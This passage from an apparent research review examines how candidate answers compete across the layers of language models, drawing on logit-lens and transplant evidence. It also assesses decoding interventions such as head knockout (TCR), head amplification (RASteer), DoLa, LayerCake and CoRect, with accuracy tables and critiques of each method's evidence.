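Deng found that removing late layers tended to change the answers on pairs with large dips, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The dip did not predict which answers changed when all the weights were rounded to three bits (quantization), which damages every layer a little. With a gentler form of rounding, the final margin was a better predictor than the dip. These results are partial evidence against the possibility that high-dip pairs are just the ones on which the model is least sure, and so the first to flip under any damage.

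But damage to the *middle* layers also harmed high-dip pairs more in some tests. When Deng removed half the channels in the middle MLPs, the pairs that failed had larger dips in both models. Compressing the middle MLPs had the same effect on role binding in Qwen2.5-3B. The dip therefore marks pairs that depend on an intact sequence of layers, not just the last ones.

Measured with the logit lens, the average commitment depth was 55 to 59% in the 32-billion-parameter models and 53 to 64% on role binding, so in most runs the right answer had taken a permanent lead well before the last 15% of the layers. That may be why about 70% of the high-dip role-binding pairs kept their answers when those layers were weakened.

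The results only partly carry over to ordinary writing. On 96 longer scenarios that the models answered in free text, damage flipped 50% of high-dip items and 36% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. When Deng compared the probabilities of complete answer phrases, weakening the last layers of Qwen2.5-7B flipped 48% of the high-dip items and none of the low-dip ones. Choosing a letter or composing a sentence evidently adds ways to fail that are unrelated to the dip.

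### Reversals that come from the lens

All these paths depend on reading states that the output layer never receives. Deng's subtraction removes a fixed preference for one word, but not every distortion. For Llama, the dip was 0.72 with the raw logit lens and 0.023 in the transplant test.

The two scores may not share a scale, so the thirtyfold difference alone proves little. The two methods also rank the models differently, which is more informative. On one set of role-binding and negation items, the logit lens measured a larger dip in Llama-3-8B than in Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.716 against 0.487), while the transplant test measured a smaller one (0.049 against 0.129). Comparing the model families by logit lens would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

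The dip shrank under a tuned lens trained on prompts like those in the test, and returned under one trained on general text. Deng argues that the first lens had learned to correct the dip away. That is plausible, because a tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, and on these prompts a dip is nearly always followed by the right answer. It is also possible that the first lens translated the middle layers properly and the second did not. Only a test that bypasses the lens, such as the transplant, can distinguish between these explanations.

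Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that the Jacobian lens's results also depend on which output layer is attached to it. He studied Olmo-3-7B at three successive stages of its training as an assistant, as it solved additions in writing. Just before the model wrote a carried digit, he read the state at layer 23 of 32 and looked up that digit's rank. Because the lens had been fitted to the base model, he decoded each state twice, once with the output layer of the model under study and once with the base model's.

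| Stage of training | Median rank, own output layer | Median rank, base output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,136 | 1.5 |
| Preference training | 33,643 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49,591 | 2 |

In the same states, the digit seems absent under one method and almost unmistakable under the other. Just before the *result* of a column, both methods ranked the right number first or second. Dalton chose only 30 cases, all because they mattered strongly to the rest of the solution, so the size of the discrepancy may not be typical. It is still a good reason to distrust any claim based on one lens that a candidate was absent from a middle layer or suddenly appeared.

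### From several candidates to one

Two recent accounts divide next-token prediction into phases, and in both, the choice between candidates comes after the winner first appears. Lombardo and colleagues tracked how the directions read by their tuned lenses change from layer to layer in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. During the first phase, which covers about the first 20% of the depth, the share of positions where the eventual token already ranks first rises from 20% to 35%.

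The second phase covers about 59% of the depth. During this phase, the eventual output token's share of first-place rankings rises to about 56%, but the plain logit lens still identifies that token at only 3 to 10% of positions. In the last phase, the layers' contributions become up to ten times larger and concentrate on a few directions, and the logit lens begins to identify the output token too.

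On this account, after nearly 80% of the layers have run, the token the model eventually predicts still ranks below another candidate at more than 40% of positions. In deeper models, most of the extra layers go to the middle phase (about 89% in Qwen2.5 and 62% in OLMo2). Lombardo and colleagues infer that larger models use their depth mainly to choose between candidates.

The number of phases is partly a result of the method, which looks for one breakpoint in each half of a hump-shaped curve and would find three phases in any such curve. The evidence is also purely correlational. The slow rise of the eventual token doesn't depend on where the boundaries lie, but it does depend on a lens trained to predict that token.

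Haim and McNamee located their boundary by intervening on the model's state in the calendar task. Pushing the state at the last position towards another month worked mainly in the last third of the layers. In a further experiment, they changed only the direction of the state or only its length. Changing the direction at the last position again worked in the last third, while changing the length had no effect at any layer. This fits the output step, where normalisation removes most differences in length before the unembedding compares the candidates.

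Pushing the last position in earlier layers has only a weak effect, which seems to conflict with Deng's transplants, where middle-layer states did steer the output. A likely reason is that later layers could still read the calendar prompt in the pushing experiment and recompute the original month, whereas the neutral prompt in Deng's transplants contained nothing they could use to correct the transplanted state.

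Interrupting a written solution has a similar effect. Dalton cut off 231 written additions after successive steps and asked for the final sum at once. The models could often give the sum before any reasoning, mostly failed after the first few steps, and recovered near the end. Halfway through, the answer had become right and stayed right in at most 18.8% of the solutions in any group. Dalton warns against concluding that the models had lost the answer, because a half-finished calculation makes them more likely to write a partial result next.

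A candidate that leads in a middle layer is much like those partial results. It is the best match for the work done so far, but later layers can still use information from the prompt to add support for another candidate. To call that lead a decision, we need evidence that the remaining layers would not reverse it when run on the original prompt.

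## What happens when researchers shift the balance

Researchers have also tried to correct errors by shifting the balance toward the right answer while the model runs. These attempts test whether candidate answers compete, because if the right answer is present but outweighed, the shift should bring it out without turning other correct answers into wrong ones.

Higher accuracy alone is not enough evidence, because researchers could also correct many errors by looking up the right answer and adding 10 to its logit. The strength of the evidence from each experiment also depends on how much information the researchers add and how many right answers their change makes wrong.

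### Removing heads as the model reasons

Li and colleagues turned their knockouts into a method for correcting a model as it generates text, called test-time correction of reasoning (TCR). TCR uses a short list, specific to each model, of heads whose removal repairs errors. The model generates text normally until the entropy of its next-token prediction exceeds a fixed threshold. A small selector network, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-0.5B, then ranks the listed heads based on the text so far. TCR removes each of the top three heads in a separate run and chooses the token by majority vote among the three predictions. Each intervention therefore requires at least three extra runs of the model and one of the selector.

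The table gives average accuracy over their seven long-reasoning tasks. It includes DoLa, an older method that compares layers (described below).

| Model | Unaltered | DoLa | TCR | TCR with an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 42.6% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 37.5% | 37.1% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 75.8% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
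| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

The oracle marks the exact positions where the model goes wrong. This requires the correct solution, so the last column estimates TCR's potential and isn't a result a user could achieve. The oracle never triggers a knockout on a correct token, so its results can't be used to check whether knockouts make correct answers wrong. The ordinary version does trigger some on correct tokens, because the model is sometimes uncertain about tokens it gets right, and accuracy still rose on nearly every task.

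In Qwen2.5-7B, the entropy trigger gained only 6.8 of the 19.6 points possible with the oracle. On many of its errors, the model's entropy may be too low to cross the threshold. In LLaMA3-8B, multiplication accuracy stayed at 0% even with the oracle, so removing the listed heads did not produce enough correct digits to solve a single problem.

TCR is fairly good evidence of competition because the selector chooses a head, not an answer. If the output changes from "Alexander" to "Matthew", the model's own remaining components produced "Matthew". The selector does add information, since Li and colleagues trained it on errors from five of the tasks, labelled with the heads that repaired them. On the two tasks not used in training, Qwen2.5-7B still gained four to five points, while LLaMA3-8B lost one point on one of them. The trained selector also beat a random choice from the same list on all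 three tasks where Li and colleagues compared the two.

Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gains either. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B itself in three ways, its average accuracy changed by −7.2, +2.2 and +2.8 points.

The benefit is smaller on more ordinary problems. On Big-GSM, a set of long mathematical word problems, TCR raised Qwen2.5-7B from 52.7% to 54.4% and Phi-3-mini from 52.5% to 53.9%. The 1.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B in the table could be chance, because each task had only 100 problems. In DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length and check its work, removing one fixed head per task at uncertain tokens raised average accuracy on three tasks from 43.6% to 47.6% and made answers 13.6% shorter.

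### Deleting the model's first choice

Li and colleagues tried a much simpler repair than knockout on Qwen2.5-7B by removing the original prediction and sampling again. This should work if most errors occur when two candidates are nearly tied and the runner-up is correct. It helped only marginally on the coin puzzle and substantially reduced accuracy on multiplication and the folder-command task. This suggests that the runner-up is often not the right answer, and that a successful knockout does more than demote the leading token.

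However, accuracy probably fell mainly because the method also deleted correct tokens, since replacing a token that was already wrong can hardly make a solution worse. Unlike a knockout, which leaves most correct predictions in place, a deletion always removes them. Deleting tokens only where the oracle marks an error would give a cleaner estimate of how often the runner-up is correct.

Direct counts from other tasks support the idea that the right answer usually isn't the runner-up. When Ravulapalli and Chadha's model named the wrong task, the right one ranked second in only 22% of cases. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 confident factual errors each from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, where the model gave its answer an average probability of at least 95% per token. The first token of the right answer ranked second in 8% (Mistral) and 11% (Qwen) of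 the errors about obscure subjects, and in 17% and 20% of those about better-known ones.

The runner-up was often not an answer. In Mistral, 27.3% of the tokens in second to fifth place were punctuation marks or fragments of at most two characters, and promoting one of these would replace a wrong answer with nonsense.

But these errors are a poor sample for finding competition. A token with 95% of the probability leads every other token by at least 2.9 logits, so choosing confident errors excludes nearly all close contests. Huang and colleagues describe the low-ranked correct tokens as suppressed, but those tokens would also rank low if the model had never formed the correct answer.

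### Strengthening reliable heads

Rai and colleagues amplified the components that favour the right answer instead of removing those that oppose it. Their method, RASteer, ranks heads by how many bracket sub-tasks they are accurate on, then by how well they combine precision and recall. It multiplies the top heads' outputs by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, which Rai and colleagues tuned on separate prompts. They applied the same factor to the same heads at every position, however many brackets the line needed.

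Suppose the right token trails by 1.5 logits, and ten reliable heads each contribute 0.2 to the margin. If nothing else in the model changes, doubling their outputs adds another 2.0 logits and puts the right token ahead by 0.5.

RASteer raised nearly all the failing models to about 100% accuracy. Amplifying just ten heads raised GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% on lines with three or four brackets. Amplifying 60 MLP neurons instead did not improve its accuracy on lines with three brackets.

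Accuracy on one and two brackets stayed almost perfect. If the amplified heads had favored "))))" on every prompt, they would have fixed the lines that needed four brackets and broken the others. Since the same heads worked for every count, their combined output must have depended on the prompt. The unaltered model therefore had information about the right count, even if only through prompt length, but other components outweighed it.

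In Pythia-6.9B, Rai and colleagues found that amplifying either of two sets of four heads, with no head in common, raised accuracy on four brackets to about 100%, so the results don't identify one particular set as the sound mechanism. Amplifying heads that the model needs for the task can also reduce accuracy. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy fell from about 100% to 4% when they added five heads to the amplified set that activation patching had identified at earlier positions.

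To check for wider damage, the researchers ran three of the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with 20 heads amplified. Llama2-7B solved nine more problems than before, Pythia-6.9B one more and CodeLlama-7B one fewer. With up to 60 heads amplified, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 points. The side effects are small, but we can't tell from an overall score whether the models made fewer bracket errors in ordinary code.

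Rai and colleagues also amplified 30 heads on two-number arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 34.7% on multiplication and from 19.9% to 34.8% on division. Llama 3 8B gained between 0.1 and 6 points, depending on the operation. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction, as one would expect if it never formed the right answers.

Pythia's gains are harder to interpret than the bracket results. For arithmetic, Rai and colleagues ranked heads by recall alone, and a head with high recall may promote many wrong numbers along with the right one. Amplifying such heads could improve accuracy just by promoting numbers in general over other tokens. Counting how many of Pythia's original errors were numbers would show whether this could explain the gains.

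### Subtracting an earlier layer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, proposed a method that doesn't require finding any attention heads. They assume that late layers add factual knowledge, so a true answer should become more likely there while a merely plausible one stays about as likely as before. In their illustration, "Seattle" is likely at every layer, and the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely only in the later ones.

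DoLa compares the model's final distribution $q_N$ with the logit lens's distribution $q_M$ at an earlier layer $M$. It gives each token $x$ the score

$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

and applies the softmax to the scores. At each step, $M$ is the layer in a preselected range whose distribution differs most from the final one. DoLa excludes any token with less than a tenth of the leading token's final probability, because the ratio can be huge for a token that is unlikely at both layers.

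For a correct token $c$ and a distractor $d$ that both pass this cut-off, the new margin is

$$F(c) - F(d) = m_N - m_M,$$

where $m_N$ and $m_M$ are the ordinary margins at the final and earlier layers. DoLa therefore favours whichever candidate gained ground between the two layers, even if the other candidate is still ahead. Some invented margins show the consequences.

| What happened to the right answer | Earlier margin | Final margin | DoLa's margin |
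|---|---|---|---|
| It was catching up | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| A distractor overtook it | +1.6 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| It stayed ahead, but its lead shrank | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

DoLa fixes the first case, worsens the second and causes the third to fail. If late layers often overrode right answers, DoLa would tend to reinforce the errors. An improvement from DoLa is therefore evidence that right answers emerge in the late layers rather than being suppressed there.

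In the original experiments on LLaMA 1 models, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA and slowed generation by only 1 to 8%. In the TCR comparison, its effect depended heavily on the task. Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.8 points on the coin puzzle but lost 4.5 on multiplication, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy on the coin puzzle fell from 51.2% to 25.8%.

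In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They first corrected an error in the original multiple-choice evaluation, which had treated DoLa's scores as log-probabilities without applying the softmax. On one TruthfulQA measure, the correction lowered LLaMA-7B's result with DoLa from 0.64 to 0.52, still above the 0.41 it scored without DoLa. Apart from LLaMA 1, only Pythia-6.9B improved substantially with DoLa. Llama 3 8B didn't change on any of the three TruthfulQA measures, and Qwen2-72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46 on the measure reported above for LLaMA-7B.

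Da Silva and colleagues suggest this happens because the right and wrong answers start to gain probability at the same layer. Before that layer, the lens may give little information about which answer the model will prefer, so DoLa would mostly subtract noise. Two tiny probabilities can still differ by several logits, enough for the noise to change the ranking.

Huang and colleagues tried 24 ways of subtracting a layer on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers, and counted both the errors fixed and the right answers broken. Subtracting layer 20 in Mistral-7B fixed 22 errors but broke 16 right answers. Among the settings that preserved at least 97% of the right answers, the best fixed only four more answers than it broke. Errors should be easier to fix when the right answer scores only slightly below the wrong one, but as noted, few of their confident errors were that close.

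Gains from a contrast can also come from something other than the contrast. In models that read images, a similar technique runs the model again with less reliable visual information and subtracts the resulting scores from the original ones. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that, under greedy decoding, this technique shifted answers toward "yes" on a test of which objects appear in a picture. That shift helps a model that answers "no" too often. Changes to the prompt or output layer that were unrelated to visual evidence produced similar gains.

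When models sample their answers, the cut-off for unlikely tokens can explain the improvement, because it makes sampling more like greedy decoding. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 57.4 for picture captions with invented objects (lower is better) under ordinary sampling, 57.2 with a contrast and 50.0 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding was also best in the other two models.

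### Subtracting a damaged run

Newer methods keep the subtraction but change what they subtract. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to choose which earlier layer's predictions to subtract, and *PruneCD* (2025) subtracts the predictions of the same model with some layers removed.

*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead disrupts the model's processing of the prompt. In LLaMA 2 7B, one run blocks attention to punctuation in the first five layers, and another blocks attention to content words in layers 5 to 16. The method subtracts each disrupted run's log-probabilities from the normal ones and averages the results, which favours answers that depend on processing the question properly. When asked for Japan's most popular sport, the model normally answers "Baseball", but with attention blocked it answers "Sumo".

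This raised the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 41.1% to 51.1%, but required two extra runs for each token. The effect depends on which layers are damaged. On a multiple-choice TruthfulQA measure, the unaltered model scored 34.2%. Blocking content words in layers 5 to 16 raised the score to 37.7%, while blocking them in layers 17 to 27 lowered it to 29.5%. But the gains could occur even if late layers hadn't overridden a right answer. A damaged run provides an estimate of what the model would write from habit, and removing that estimate could help whether or not the candidates compete in the late layers.

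In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) target suppression more directly. They studied 500 questions where a supplied document conflicted with the model's memory. In 282 of them, the logit lens ranked the document's answer first at some layer, but the model wrote something else. In 128 of these, the document's answer stayed first until the last layer. Ranking first at one layer is a loose standard, however, because the lens is often misleading.

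CoRect runs the model with and without the document and picks a target token that the document makes more likely and that the last layer attends to. It then looks for MLP outputs that lower the target's logit. If $u$ is such an output and $w$ is the target's unembedding column, CoRect adds

$$-\alpha\,\frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

to the residual stream. With $\alpha = 1$, this exactly cancels the MLP's negative contribution, and with a larger $\alpha$ it turns the contribution into support.

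Across six question-answering datasets, CoRect raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 66.9% to 73.0%. On NQ-Swap, where the document contradicts the model's memory, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 80.2%. But a simpler method, which only adjusts the final scores by contrasting runs with and without the document, reached 79.4% on the same dataset. With LLaMA3-8B, it did slightly better than CoRect (80.1% against 79.3%). CoRect had a clear advantage on some other datasets, including math problems about tables.

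Cancelling MLP outputs therefore added little in the most direct conflicts. The correction also raises the target's logit by construction, so it could help even if no MLP had specifically suppressed that token. Ma and colleagues found that their correction worked better than writing the target token directly, but a stricter control would add the same amount to the target's final logit without using the MLP outputs. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from identifying the answer the document supports.

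### Changing the balance through training

Training can change the size of a wrong answer's lead without making the model answer correctly. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the standard objective keeps rewarding a wider gap between them. Huang and colleagues capped this reward. After eight passes over the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors on 22,267 questions with the cap and 2,409 without it. The cap mainly prevented further training from doing damage, since accuracy with it was 47.6%, the same as after one pass, while standard training reduced accuracy to 43.8%.

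Deng fine-tuned models on his paired prompts to change how they reach the answer. On these prompts, the wrong answer often leads in the middle layers before the right one overtakes it. He trained one version just to produce the right final answer, and another with an added penalty when the logit lens showed the wrong answer ahead between 30% and 85% of the model's depth.

The training penalised the lens's readings directly, so Deng checked the result with his transplant test. The table gives the causal dip for each version.

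| Model | Before training | Trained on final answers | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

The penalty cut the dip by 67% in the smaller Qwen model and 70% in the larger one. Accuracy was nearly the same with either kind of training, at 100% in the smaller model and 99.6% or more in the larger one. The training supplied the right answers, so the high accuracy isn't evidence that the models already had them.

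The penalty made the larger Qwen model more robust when Deng compressed its middle MLPs. Over three training runs, accuracy after compression averaged 94.3% with the penalty and 87.2% without it. Accuracy was higher with the penalty in all three runs, and the difference was statistically clear in two. The penalty gave no clear advantage when he rounded the weights to three bits. Since both kinds of training produced nearly perfect answers, the model didn't need an early lead for the wrong answer to succeed, and such a lead didn't prevent success while the later layers remained intact.
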